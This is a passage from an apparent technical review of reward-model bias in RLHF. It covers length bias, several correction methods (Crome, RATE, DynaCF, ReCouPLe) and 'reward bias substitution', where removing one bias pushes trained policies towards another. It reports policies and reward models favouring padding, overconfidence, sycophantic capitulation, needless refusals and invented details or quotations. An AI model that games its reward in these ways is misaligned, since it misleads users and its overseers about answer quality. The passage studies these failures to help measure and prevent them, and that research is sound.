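The difference appears when somebody edits an answer. An answer that is shorter than its rival and reads as worse wins 8% of the time. If somebody pads it until it is longer than its rival, without changing how well it reads, it still wins 8% of the time in the first situation but 57% in the second.

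Even this experiment identifies only what causes people's choices. If people prefer longer answers, the developer still has to decide whether length makes an answer better. Srivastava and colleagues require the effect of a causal attribute to hold when the labellers change, which rules out one group's peculiar taste but not a taste everybody shares. Ng and colleagues' recovery conditions don't rule out a shared taste either.

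### Length that carries content

Some attributes, such as length, are partly informative. "Take one tablet, but not with grapefruit juice" is longer than "Take one tablet" because it includes a warning. Removing the extra words would remove the warning, so the effect of length with everything else fixed is not quite well defined.

Suppose each useful extra word raises an answer's quality by 0.02 points, each word of filler lowers it by 0.01, and 60% of the extra words in ordinary long answers are useful. The average extra word then raises quality by $0.6 \times 0.02 - 0.4 \times 0.01 = 0.008$ points. A reward model that learns this average is right about ordinary answers, but a policy that adds only filler gains 0.008 points of reward per word while quality falls by 0.01. Listing the warning as causal and treating the word count as spurious fixes this only if the reward model can recognise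 a useful warning.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *DynaCF* that a longer or better formatted winning answer does no harm if the reward model would still prefer it with those surface features neutralised.

The value of an attribute also depends on the prompt. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) note in *RATE* that a recipe is helpful for a question about cooking but not for one about history. Crome handles this by having a language model, the oracle, write a new list of attributes for each prompt. In one of Srivastava and colleagues' examples, the prompt asks for a table showing two potential causes of global warming. The oracle's list gives accuracy a weight of 0.30, completeness 0.25, clarity 0.20, format 0.15 and conciseness 0.10. Format is included because the user wanted a table. In a separate experiment, Srivastava and colleagues use length and formatting as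 examples of commonly spurious attributes. Both choices are defensible, so Crome depends heavily on the oracle getting the list right for each prompt.

Differences between people are harder to accommodate. If one reader wants a short answer and another a thorough one, conciseness improves the answer for the first and may spoil it for the second. A list that depends only on the prompt has to be a compromise between them.

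### A language model as the source of rubrics

In Crome, the oracle also rewrites answers to make them better or worse on one listed attribute at a time. The reward model trains on the resulting pairs, along with the original comparisons and neutral pairs, which are pairs of answers that it should score equally.

The oracle sees example answers when it writes the list, so its rubrics aren't fully independent of the comparisons. In the global warming example, its rubric treats an answer as more complete if it illustrates the effects of land use and acknowledges that warming has many causes. The winning answer does both and the losing answer does neither. The rubric may therefore partly describe the winning answer, including any bias that helped it win. The illustration is also doubtful, because it has cleared land reflecting less sunlight, whereas clearing a forest usually makes the land more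 reflective. The oracle lists factual errors as reducing accuracy, but this only helps if it notices them.

Srivastava and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.0 Flash with Gemma-3-27B, a smaller open model, to test how much the choice of oracle matters. The table gives accuracy in per cent. RRM is an earlier method that adds training pairs with answers borrowed from other prompts. Chat-Hard, Safety and Reasoning are parts of RewardBench, and reWordBench modifies RewardBench's examples, for instance with paraphrases and typing errors.

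| Reward model | reWordBench | RewardBench | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 59.97 | 80.61 | 63.38 | 76.08 | 84.80 |
| RRM | 64.68 | 82.53 | 72.04 | 73.78 | 87.36 |
| Crome, Gemma oracle | 67.90 | 85.15 | 68.75 | 83.51 | 91.13 |
| Crome, Gemini oracle | 73.07 | 87.84 | 72.30 | 87.14 | 94.39 |

With the Gemma oracle, Crome keeps about 60% of its gain over the ordinary reward model on both benchmarks, although it falls behind RRM on Chat-Hard. So the method doesn't depend on one particular oracle, but a better oracle helps a lot. Since each oracle wrote both the rubrics and the rewrites, the comparison doesn't show whether the rubrics or the rewrites made the difference.

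It also provides very little evidence about shared errors. Google makes both oracles, and Gemma builds on the research behind Gemini, so the two may well make similar mistakes. Suppose each oracle lists a wrong attribute for 10% of prompts. Both are wrong on 1% of prompts if their errors are independent, and on 10% if they make the same mistakes. The scores in the table could be the same in either case. A benchmark would expose a shared error only if its own labels were free of that error. The final version of the paper also analyses how far different oracles' attributes overlap, but both correct lists and shared mistakes would produce overlap.

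Srivastava and colleagues also used the oracles to judge RewardBench pairs. The trained reward models scored 2.9 points higher than Gemini and 2.2 points higher than Gemma. This is good evidence that Crome does more than copy the oracle's verdicts, but a reward model can outperform its oracle overall and still inherit its mistakes about which attributes matter.

The other test replaced the oracle's rubrics with five fixed attributes: emoji, length, formatting, fluency, and active or passive voice. Accuracy on RewardBench fell considerably, so the content of the rubrics matters. But the replacement list was deliberately poor and was the same for every prompt. A more informative control would give each prompt a list the oracle wrote for a different prompt.

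Crome is also tested directly on length. On RewardBench pairs where the correct answer is at least 100 tokens shorter than the incorrect one, it is right 83.2% of the time, compared with 67.7% for RRM and 63.5% for the ordinary model. This is a large improvement, but a reward model that had learned to score shorter answers higher would also do well here. The result needs a matching figure for pairs where the correct answer is longer.

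### What else a rewrite changes

Even if the list of causal attributes is perfect, a rewrite meant to change one of them may change other attributes too. In the global warming example, the rewrite that improves accuracy adds explanations of how greenhouse gases trap heat and how darker surfaces absorb radiation, so it also makes the answer longer. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that some spurious attributes change along with the causal ones. They also offer a theorem about recovering the weights of the causal attributes from rewritten pairs, but it assumes that changing a causal attribute leaves every spurious one unchanged, so it doesn't cover this case.

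In practice they rely on neutral pairs, which put two answers under an unrelated prompt and train the reward model to score them equally. These pairs leave an ambiguity much like the one with the boxes. Let $\rho$ be 1 if an answer is relevant to its prompt and 0 otherwise, let $c$ be its causal quality, and let $s$ be its length. Compare

$$r_1 = \rho\, c \qquad \text{and} \qquad r_2 = \rho\,(c + s).$$

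Under an unrelated prompt, both rewards give every answer zero, so both satisfy the neutral pairs. When a rewrite makes an answer better and longer, both score the rewrite higher. But $r_2$ still rewards length in every relevant answer. Srivastava and colleagues describe the same effect for bullet points, which the reward model learns from the ties to reward "only if the content of the answer is relevant to the query".

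Some of Crome's other training pairs count against $r_2$. For instance, if the oracle lists conciseness, some of the improved answers are shorter. A more direct solution is a neutral pair under the original prompt. Srivastava and colleagues tried this by rewriting the losing answer to match the winner's causal qualities while keeping its own style. This version did best on reWordBench, but neutral pairs under unrelated prompts did best on RewardBench. They also found that the rewritten answers matched the winners' content only imperfectly. Labelling two answers of unequal quality as a tie teaches the reward model to ignore a real difference.

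### Rewriting twice

RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator) tries to cancel the side effects of rewriting. It measures how much an existing reward model responds to an attribute $W$, such as length or positive sentiment. The quantity of interest is the average treatment effect,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(x, y(1)) - R(x, y(0))\big],$$

where $y(1)$ and $y(0)$ are versions of an answer that differ only in whether they have the attribute.

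Reber and colleagues used GPT-4o to write the missing versions and found that it corrects typing errors without being asked. In one test, they added such errors to film reviews that begin with a vowel. One of these reviews scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant and also corrected the spelling, and the rewrite scored −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite would make it seem that beginning with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. RATE has GPT-4o rewrite the rewrite so that it begins with a vowel again. This second rewrite also scored −5.6, so the difference between the two rewrites is zero.

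To see when this works in general, let $Z$ stand for everything that the rewriter leaves alone and $\xi$ for the other things it may change. Suppose the reward is a sum,

$$R = R_{W,Z}(x, W, Z) + R_{\xi}(x, \xi),$$

and $\xi$ has the same distribution after a rewrite in either direction. The expected difference between the two rewrites is then

$$R_{W,Z}(x,1,Z) - R_{W,Z}(x,0,Z) + \mathbb{E}\big[R_\xi(x,\xi)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[R_\xi(x,\xi)\big].$$

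The last two terms cancel, leaving the effect of $W$. If the original answer is one side of the comparison, its own $\xi$ replaces one of the averages, and the two terms may not cancel.

The sum matters because it excludes interactions between attributes. Suppose a reward model gives clean reviews 5 points if they are positive and 2 if they are negative, but gives badly typed reviews 3 and 1. Positive sentiment adds 3 points in clean text and 2 in badly typed text. If the rewriter always corrects the typing, RATE estimates 3 for both.

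The other assumption fails when a side effect depends on the direction of the rewrite. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4o made the sentiment of a text about a criminal justice degree negative by changing what the degree "is able to" do to what it "is unable to" do. The score fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then rose to 0.109 when a second rewrite restored the positive version. RATE counts the 0.070 difference between the two rewrites as an effect of sentiment, although the factual claim changed too. A second rewrite can't cancel such a change because it reverses the claim along with the sentiment.

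In tests with a known answer, double rewriting worked well. As Reber and colleagues put typing errors in more of the words in reviews that began with a vowel, the estimates from unedited reviews and from single rewrites became more negative, while RATE's stayed near zero. They also used a sentiment classifier as a reward model, assuming that length should not affect its scores. RATE's estimate of the effect of length stayed near zero even when every positive review in the sample was long and every negative one was short. The estimate from single rewrites was also small but drifted downwards.

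On several leading reward models, RATE found much smaller effects of length than a plain comparison of long and short answers did. The researchers suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. In the eight randomly chosen examples they print of answers rewritten to change their length, the longer version scores an average of 0.019 higher when an original is compared with its rewrite, and 0.002 higher when two rewrites are compared. Eight answers are far too few for an estimate, but they show how large the correction can be.

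The conclusion about length bias seems too strong, because shortening a text removes content that lengthening it can't restore. One of the eight answers, about leaving the website Digg, was long to begin with. GPT-4o shortened it and then lengthened it again, partly by adding that the move was "quite a journey". For an answer like this, RATE compares a summary with a padded summary, so it measures the effect of GPT-4o's padding. A small effect suggests that this kind of filler has little influence on the reward, but it is weak evidence about the effect of length in ordinary answers. It also doesn't rule out strong length bias in other reward models, such as the older one that Fein and colleagues tested with padded mathematics solutions.

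### Neutralising surface cues by rule

DynaCF uses simple rules, rather than free rewriting by a language model, to alter formatting, verbosity, tone and stock phrases in the winning answer. Automatic checks discard versions that stray too far from the original. In mathematics and code, the numbers and other key elements have to stay the same. DynaCF doesn't change the losing answer.

If $m$ is the winning answer's margin over the losing one and $m_k$ is the margin with the $k$-th of $K$ altered versions in its place, the sensitivity of the pair is

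$$s = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(|m - m_k| + \mu\,\mathbb{1}[m_k < 0]\Big),$$

where $\mu$ sets an extra penalty for versions that lose. During training, DynaCF recalculates $s$ with the current reward model and gives the pair a weight of $\max(0.1,\, 1-s)$. For example, if the margin falls from 1.2 to 0.5 when the headings and stock phrases go, the weight is 0.3. Any pair whose average shift is 0.9 or more gets the minimum weight.

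Liu and colleagues trained reward models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer3. The smaller model's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 50.0% on RM-Bench's Hard pairs, where style favours the wrong answer, and from 74.4% to 78.2% on Normal pairs. It barely changed on Easy pairs (91.3% to 91.1%). The larger model improved from 49.8% to 54.4% on Hard pairs and also lost nothing on Easy ones. These results are better than DIR's with a strong penalty, which improved accuracy on Hard pairs but greatly reduced it on Easy ones. They suggest that the smaller model in particular became better at judging content, beyond just relying less on style.

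Calculating sensitivities once, before training, lowered the smaller model's overall accuracy from 69.0% to 66.4%, while updating them continually raised it to 73.1%. So whether a pair encourages a shortcut depends on the state of the reward model as well as on the text.

But whoever writes DynaCF's rules still has to decide which edits preserve meaning. If a rule removes "I'm not certain, but" as verbosity, the edited answer claims more than the original. A good reward model should then change its score, but DynaCF would reduce the weight of that pair. Liu and colleagues concede that their edits may occasionally remove useful information. The formula also counts a negative $m_k$ against a pair even if $m$ was already negative, so hard pairs that the model hasn't yet learned can lose weight. Liu and colleagues did not train any policies in their experiments.

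### Asking people for their reasons

Hwang and colleagues' method, ReCouPLe, takes the causal signal from the person who makes the comparison. Each preference comes with a short reason, such as "because it avoids collisions". A fixed language model turns the reason into a vector $\psi$, and a trainable encoder turns a recording of the robot's behaviour into a vector $\phi$. The method splits $\phi$ into a part that lies along the reason and a remainder:

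$$\phi_{\parallel} = \frac{\phi^\top \psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_{\perp} = \phi - \phi_{\parallel}.$$

Multiplying each part by a vector for the task description gives that part's contribution to the reward. Training makes the first part's contribution predict the preference. The stricter of two versions also penalises any difference in the second part's contribution between the two recordings.

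Suppose the first coordinate of $\phi$ records size and the second records colour. The reason is "large", so $\psi = (1,0)$, and the task vector is $(1,1)$. The large red box is at $(1,1)$ and the small blue one is at $(0,0)$. The part along the reason explains the preference. The remainder differs by 1 between the two boxes, so the encoder has to stop distinguishing the colours there.

This doesn't fully remove the ambiguity, because the encoder also determines what the first coordinate represents. If it puts red boxes at $(1,0)$ and blue ones at $(0,0)$, it satisfies both terms just as well, but the direction labelled "large" represents colour. A stated reason resolves the ambiguity only if people also give it in comparisons where size and colour don't vary together. Hwang and colleagues reuse the same reasons across several tasks, which could supply such comparisons.

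Hwang and colleagues tested their method in simulations where colour correlated with size during training and the colours were swapped during testing. They report that it predicted preferences with up to 1.5 times the baselines' accuracy, and that policies trained with the learned reward did up to twice as well on new manipulation tasks. In these robot simulations, "large" has a clear meaning and the experimenters control both size and colour. People's stated reasons for preferring a text are vaguer and perhaps less reliable, since someone who likes an answer for its length may sincerely call it thorough.

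### Evidence that would settle the dispute

The most useful evidence would come from editing one attribute of an answer and asking people to choose again. Such evidence already exists for some spurious attributes. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment, human judges did not favour answers with magnified cues.

The equivalent test for an oracle's rubrics would use prompts not used in training. Human judges would compare each original answer with a version improved on one listed attribute, without knowing which was the rewrite. Some rewrites should target attributes from another prompt's list. If the judges liked these just as much, the oracle's choice of attributes for each prompt would add nothing. Other judges would record what else each rewrite had changed. With 400 rewrites, an observed error rate of 10% would have a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, so the study needn't be very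 large. Repeating it with different groups of judges would test whether the same attributes matter to other labellers.

These methods come with weaker checks. Srivastava and colleagues describe prompting a language model to verify the attribute lists and running automated checks, such as fluency scoring, on the rewrites. Reber and colleagues say that rewrite quality has no ground truth but is not too difficult to judge by reading, and they print random samples so readers can check.

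Crome also filters the rewritten pairs, keeping those on which an ordinary reward model is uncertain or disagrees with the label. The filter is meant to select informative examples, but it can also increase the share of mislabelled ones. Suppose 5% of the labels are wrong, and the filter keeps 80% of the mislabelled pairs and 20% of the rest. Mislabelled pairs then make up $0.04/(0.04+0.19)$, or 17%, of what remains. Human judges should therefore check the pairs that survive the filter, because a sample of all the rewrites could greatly understate the error rate in the training data.

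## Whether removing one bias shifts pressure to another

Even if a developer is right that length is spurious, removing its effect from the score may not improve the policy. Training still pushes the policy towards whatever else the corrected reward model scores highly, which may be worse than long answers. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues call this problem reward bias substitution in *Reward Bias Substitution* (May 2026, since revised), and argue that the usual tests of a correction cannot detect it.

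### The classes of outcome

The definition starts from a list of measurable features of an answer, $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_K$, such as its length and how confident it sounds. A linear regression of the score on these features, over the audit distribution (the fixed set of answers used for testing), gives each feature a coefficient $g_i$, the score's reliance on it. A single-axis mitigation is any change to the score that brings one coefficient closer to zero. The simplest kind subtracts that feature's contribution:

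$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - g_i\,\phi_i(x,y).$$

Lamparth and colleagues then compare the optimal policies for $r$ and $r'$ at the same KL penalty $\beta$. They classify the result by how the true reward and the averages of the other spurious features change.

| True reward | Other spurious features keep their averages | At least one average changes |
|---|---|---|
| rises | success | contaminated success |
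| stays the same | no effect | neutral substitution |
| falls | overcorrection | harmful substitution |

The class can also depend on which audit distribution the developer used. Suppose the score contains the term $\phi_1 + \phi_1^2$, where $\phi_1$ is length in standard deviations from the average. The regression gives length a coefficient of 1 on answers of average length, but about −1.4 on answers 1.5 standard deviations shorter, because the curve slopes downwards there. Subtracting that negative contribution adds a reward for length. In the paper's simulation, the correction fitted on average-length answers lowers the true reward, while the one fitted on shorter answers raises it.

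### A case with two features

Suppose that length and stated confidence are Gaussian under the reference policy, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and that their correlation is −0.5 because longer answers contain more hedging. The score is length plus confidence. For a score with weights $c$, the solution to the KL-penalised objective is the same Gaussian with its mean moved by $\Sigma c/\beta$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix. Before the correction, the shift is

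$$\frac{1}{\beta}\begin{pmatrix}1 & -0.5\\ -0.5 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix} = \frac{1}{\beta}\begin{pmatrix}0.5\\0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

Removing length from the score changes the weights to $(0,1)$, and the shift becomes $(-0.5,\,1)/\beta$. Answers get shorter, as intended, but the shift towards confidence doubles. The reward for length had partly offset the reward for confidence by favouring hedged answers. Both policies have a KL divergence of $0.5/\beta^2$ from the reference policy, so stronger optimisation does not explain the doubling.

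How correcting for length affects confidence depends on the sign of the correlation. At +0.5, the shift is $(1.5,\,1.5)/\beta$ before the correction and $(0.5,\,1)/\beta$ after it, so correcting for length also reduces the drift towards confidence. In general, removing a length weight of $a$ changes average confidence by $-\rho a/\beta$, where $\rho$ is the correlation.

Length and confidence are plausibly negatively correlated. Lamparth and colleagues cite evidence that models write more when they are uncertain, and that reward models score the same answer higher when it ends with a higher stated confidence. The evidence on sycophancy is mixed. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a dispute. After controlling for model and prompt, answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were 124.5 characters shorter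 than the rest. But they also cite work by Beigi and colleagues in which optimising a policy to exploit either length or sycophancy increased the other.

The definition doesn't make this distinction, because it counts any change in another spurious feature as redirection, even a fall. A more useful definition would count only changes that move a feature further from where it should be.

A second difficulty is that comparing policies at a fixed $\beta$ can make a perfect correction count as overcorrection. Suppose the true reward is accuracy, the score is length plus accuracy, and length and accuracy have a correlation of 0.5. The original score raises average accuracy by $1.5/\beta$, while a perfectly corrected score, which contains only accuracy, raises it by $1/\beta$. But the corrected score also moves the policy less, with a KL divergence of $0.5/\beta^2$ instead of $1.5/\beta^2$. Multiplying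 the corrected score by $\sqrt{3}$ makes the divergences equal, and accuracy then rises by $1.73/\beta$. Lamparth and colleagues recommend a version of the correction that rescales scores to keep their spread constant, which makes exactly this adjustment if the audit answers come from the reference policy.

### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

In their main experiment, they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B on prompts from UltraFeedback, a collection of general requests. They used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They subtracted $\lambda$ points from an answer's score for every 100 tokens, with $\lambda$ at 0, 4 or 8, and ran 600 steps with four random seeds at each setting.

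To measure confidence, they asked the model factual questions from TriviaQA and had it state the probability that its answer was right. The ranking row gives the chance that a correct answer received a higher stated confidence than an incorrect one. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| | Starting model | $\lambda=0$ | $\lambda=4$ | $\lambda=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
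| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Confidence ranks right above wrong | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers abandoned when the user objects | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The larger penalty clearly reduced accuracy. Training without a penalty left accuracy unchanged, so reinforcement learning alone doesn't explain the drop. The size of the drop is uncertain, because the 95% interval for accuracy at $\lambda=8$ runs from 0.29 to 0.52. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have missed the drop.

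It is less clear whether optimisation pressure moved from length to confidence. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, and about four fifths of that growth came from lower accuracy. The definition concerns the features of answers to the training prompts, but the researchers measured confidence on trivia questions that asked for a number. They say they did not test whether the score relies more on confidence after training. To check this, they propose regressing the scores of answers to the same prompt on stated confidence, controlling for length.

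The penalty may also have been far too strong. Unpenalised training had lengthened answers by only 12 tokens, with a cap of 256 during training, so there was little length bias to correct. At $\lambda=8$, answers were 22 tokens shorter than the starting model's. The researchers chose the coefficients by hand instead of estimating how much the score relied on length, and a penalty of more than twice that reliance would reverse it and make it stronger than before. In the two-feature case, subtracting a length weight of 2 instead of 1 gives a shift of $(-1.5,\,1.5)/\beta$, which triples the original drift towards confidence.

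At $\lambda=4$, length returned to roughly the starting model's level. Accuracy was 0.52, with an interval from 0.47 to 0.57, and confidence was also near the threshold for significance. Lamparth and colleagues attribute these borderline results to having only four seeds. The results are equally consistent with a moderate correction doing little harm, and running more seeds at $\lambda=4$ would be more informative than testing a stronger penalty.

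The results on sycophancy don't support the theory either. If answers that endorse bad behaviour are shorter, a length penalty should make the policy more sycophantic, but the rate at which it abandoned correct answers after an objection showed no consistent trend. This is only weak evidence against the prediction, because the rate was already high at the start and giving in to an objection differs from endorsing bad behaviour.

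An earlier experiment by Miao and colleagues, separate from their work on InfoRM, provides some support. They trained three other language models with a length penalty of the same form. Win rates still fell late in training, and the remaining problem was needless refusals. They gave examples of these refusals but did not compare refusal rates with those of an unpenalised policy.

### Two published corrections under best-of-$N$

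Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested two corrections for length. Huang and colleagues' calibration fits a smooth curve of score against length and subtracts it from the score. Fein and colleagues' probe finds the direction in the reward model's internal representation that separates long from short answers, and removes it. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct generated 64 answers to each prompt, and each of five reward models selected the highest-scoring one before and after correction.

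Across all AlpacaEval answers pooled together, the calibration reduced the average correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 in absolute value, as designed. But best-of-$N$ compares only answers to the same prompt, so the table gives the average correlation within prompts. This is followed by the length-controlled win rate of the corrected choices against the original ones, where 50% means no difference.

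| Reward model | Correlation before | After calibration | After probe | Win rate, calibration | Win rate, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| Allen Institute, 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork Llama, 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork Qwen, 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork Qwen, 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

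The calibration can succeed overall but fail within prompts. Suppose one prompt has answers of 100 and 200 words that both score 1, and another has answers of 400 and 500 words that both score 4. Within each prompt, the score does not vary with length, but a straight line fitted to all four answers rises by 0.009 points per word. Subtracting that line leaves the longer answer to each prompt 0.9 points below the shorter one. DIR avoids this particular mistake because it compares the two answers in a pair.

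The calibration mostly had small effects on quality, except in mathematics, where best-of-64 accuracy with the Allen Institute's model fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. The researchers used the same untuned calibration strength throughout, as the original implementation did. The probe did better, raising the win rate for four of the five models, though Lamparth and Fein are also among its inventors.

These tests are good evidence that developers should measure bias within prompts. They are weaker evidence that developers need an optimised policy to find the fault, because the correlation within prompts comes from the same fixed samples as the overall correlation. The tests also can't distinguish substitution from overcorrection, because they measured only length.

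The probe's result on the Allen Institute's model is harder to explain away. The correlation with length almost disappeared within prompts too, yet the corrected choices won only 46.2% of comparisons.

Direct preference optimisation provides a clearer example of a bias that appears only in the policy's own answers. Lamparth and colleagues cite experiments by Park and colleagues in which a trained policy's implicit reward correlated weakly with length on the preference data but substantially on answers sampled from the policy. With a length penalty in the objective, length still explained 19% to 37% of the variation in that reward in 11 of 12 settings.

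### What a fixed test set cannot establish

The paper's impossibility theorem covers every test that uses only the audit distribution, even one with access to the true reward. Any such test gives the same result in four situations where the correction has different outcomes: success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection.

The proof uses three Gaussian features, which can be thought of as length, confidence and accuracy. The true reward is accuracy, the original score is the sum of all three, and the correction removes length. The features are independent in the audit distribution. The four situations differ only in the reference policy, where length may be correlated with confidence and accuracy. The correction changes the average of each of these two features by minus its correlation with length, divided by $\beta$.

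| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence, times $\beta$ | Change in accuracy, times $\beta$ | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | overcorrection |

The value 0.1 stands for any small positive number. No test on the audit answers can distinguish the rows, because the audit distribution does not depend on the reference policy.

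Confidence falls from $1.5/\beta$ to $1/\beta$ in the two rows where it changes, so the case labelled as substitution has less of the other bias than before. This is a flaw in the definition more than in the proof. If the correlation between length and confidence is changed from 0.5 to −0.5, confidence rises in both rows and the rest of the argument still holds.

The theorem is correct, but it assumes that the audit distribution contains no information about the reference policy. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that if the audit answers come from that policy, a developer can weight each one by $\exp(r/\beta)$ to estimate what the optimised policy would do. This works only when optimisation is mild. In the two-feature case, matching the precision of one answer from the optimised policy takes about 2.7 weighted answers at $\beta=1$ and nearly nine million at $\beta=0.25$.

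A fixed test can also reveal remaining bias. In all four rows, regressing the corrected score on the features shows that the score still rewards confidence as much as accuracy. The test can't measure how much harm this will do, but a careful developer would not call the reward model unbiased.

A correction can also change the size of the scores. Halving every score has the same effect on the policy as doubling $\beta$, but it doesn't change accuracy on comparisons. Lamparth and colleagues therefore ask developers to report the standard deviation of the scores before and after a correction.

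The matching sufficiency theorem states that the outcome can be identified from the optimised policies before and after the correction, the true reward, and a list of the spurious features. The proof is short because these quantities define the classes. A developer can use the theorem to decide what to measure, but it doesn't provide the true reward or a complete list of spurious features.

With real data, no average stays exactly the same, so the paper allows a margin for sampling error on each feature. It deliberately does not adjust for testing many features at once. With 20 independent features and 95% intervals, at least one would appear to change in 64% of cases even if the bias correction affected none of them. A very large sample makes even trivial changes detectable, so a developer would need to decide in advance how large a change matters.

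### How well benchmarks predict policy quality

In practice, fixed benchmarks predict policy quality fairly well when the reward models differ a lot, but poorly when they are all good. In the most systematic test that Lamparth and colleagues cite, Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on labels with varying amounts of error, then optimised policies against them. The rank correlation between RewardBench accuracy and policy quality was 0.75 for best-of-$N$ and 0.61 for PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard RLHF algorithm. Adding more answers per prompt raised the correlation by only about 0.05.

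*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reports results for stronger reward models. Eight of these models came from the same family as the policy and scored between 55.5 and 68.5 on the new benchmark. The policies trained against them with PPO all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The reward model with the lowest benchmark score produced the best policy, and the correlation between benchmark score and policy score across the eight is −0.2. For best-of-$N$ it is 0.35. The policies' scores were so close that much of the ordering may be noise, but a developer choosing among the eight reward models would have gained little from the benchmark.

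Ivison and colleagues found a similar mismatch with four reward models. The model with the highest RewardBench score, 79.8, produced the weakest policy, while one scoring 73.6 produced the strongest. Lamparth and colleagues caution that the policies' averages spanned only 1.2 points and came from single runs.

A better fixed test may help. *R-Align* (2026) tested reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. On HelpSteer3, their accuracy lay between 73% and 76% and correlated at only 0.37 with the quality of the trained policies. A measure that also checks the reasoning correlated at 0.95. Both measures use fixed comparisons, so the impossibility theorem doesn't mean that every such test predicts badly. But the researchers devised the better measure themselves, and it needs confirmation on other models. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) makes a similar claim for its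 own benchmark, which it compares with both best-of-$N$ and PPO results.

None of these correlations directly measures substitution between biases. A benchmark could predict a policy's average quality perfectly and still not show that a correction had replaced long answers with overconfident ones.

### The survey of published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues classified 30 published corrections and found none with enough evidence to establish success by their definition. In five, the true reward fell in at least one setting, although the evidence for two of these comes from Lamparth and colleagues' own re-test. Another twelve had evidence of better policies, but nobody had measured a stated list of other biases in those policies. For the remaining thirteen, nobody had measured the change in policy quality.

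The survey provides evidence about testing, but it doesn't show that 25 of the corrections caused substitution. InfoRM and CausalRM are not among the 30 because the paper doesn't cite them, though it does cite the papers on Crome and DIR.

DIR's tests of trained policies closely resemble those of the twelve. The InfoRM experiments came somewhat closer to what Lamparth and colleagues ask for, because GPT-4's check for hacked answers would have caught a shift from length to repetition or needless refusals, though probably not a shift to unjustified confidence.

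### Methods that name no bias

Crome, InfoRM and CausalRM do not single out length, so the definition of a single-axis mitigation doesn't fit them well. With no named target, every spurious feature is off-target, and a reduction in any of them would count as redirection. A more substantial defence of these methods is that substitution needs another spurious feature that the corrected score still rewards, so a method that removes all such features at once leaves the policy with nothing else to exploit.

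The reply is correct for complete removal. In the two-feature case, setting both weights to zero removes both drifts, and halving both weights halves both drifts. Uneven removal can increase one of them. If a method removes 90% of the length weight and 10% of the confidence weight, the new weights are $(0.1,\,0.9)$ and the shift is $(-0.35,\,0.85)/\beta$, so the drift towards confidence is 70% larger than before. With 90% of the length weight gone, the method must remove at least 45% of the confidence weight to avoid increasing that drift.

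InfoRM is likely to remove cues unevenly, because its bottleneck keeps those that strongly predict the label and drops the weak ones. If it kept length and dropped confidence in this example, the shift would be $(1,\,-0.5)/\beta$, and the drift towards length would double. CausalRM's ranking loss also favours strong cues. This is a reason to check whether the surviving cues became stronger, though it doesn't refute the two methods' good results with trained policies.

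Crome seems less likely to shift pressure to another bias, since its neutral pairs train the reward model to ignore many differences between answers without anyone having to specify them. It is more likely to fail on a feature that the oracle wrongly treats as quality. An oracle that lists clarity as a causal attribute may well rewrite a hedged answer as a confident one and label it an improvement. The reward for length would then fall while the reward for confidence rose, which is harmful when length and confidence are negatively correlated.

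Lamparth and colleagues argue that the same limits apply to corrections that target several named features. Coefficients of zero on the audit distribution do not guarantee zero on the optimised policy's answers, so that policy still needs testing. Even then, they say, a developer can claim only "no substitution within the measured panel", because the policy may exploit a feature outside it. They also warn that removing several correlated features together can remove useful information.

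Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy examined the reward model from the length-penalty experiment, using rewrites that kept length constant, and found other biases that a policy could exploit. The model rewarded 10 of 17 candidate attributes that a separate judge model disfavoured, including triple spaces between words, invented supporting details and a fabricated quotation from a named official. A developer would be unlikely to put triple spaces on a list of biases, which favours methods that don't need a list, provided they remove such features fairly evenly. Wang and colleagues caution that a policy won't necessarily learn every bias in its reward model.

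### Measurements that would settle it

The most useful experiment would train policies against an ordinary reward model and against versions corrected with Crome, DIR, InfoRM and CausalRM, using the same comparisons and prompts. It should compare the policies at equal KL divergence as well as at equal $\beta$, so that a change in score scale isn't mistaken for a change in bias. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using at least two reference policies from different model families, though their own length-penalty experiment did not do so.

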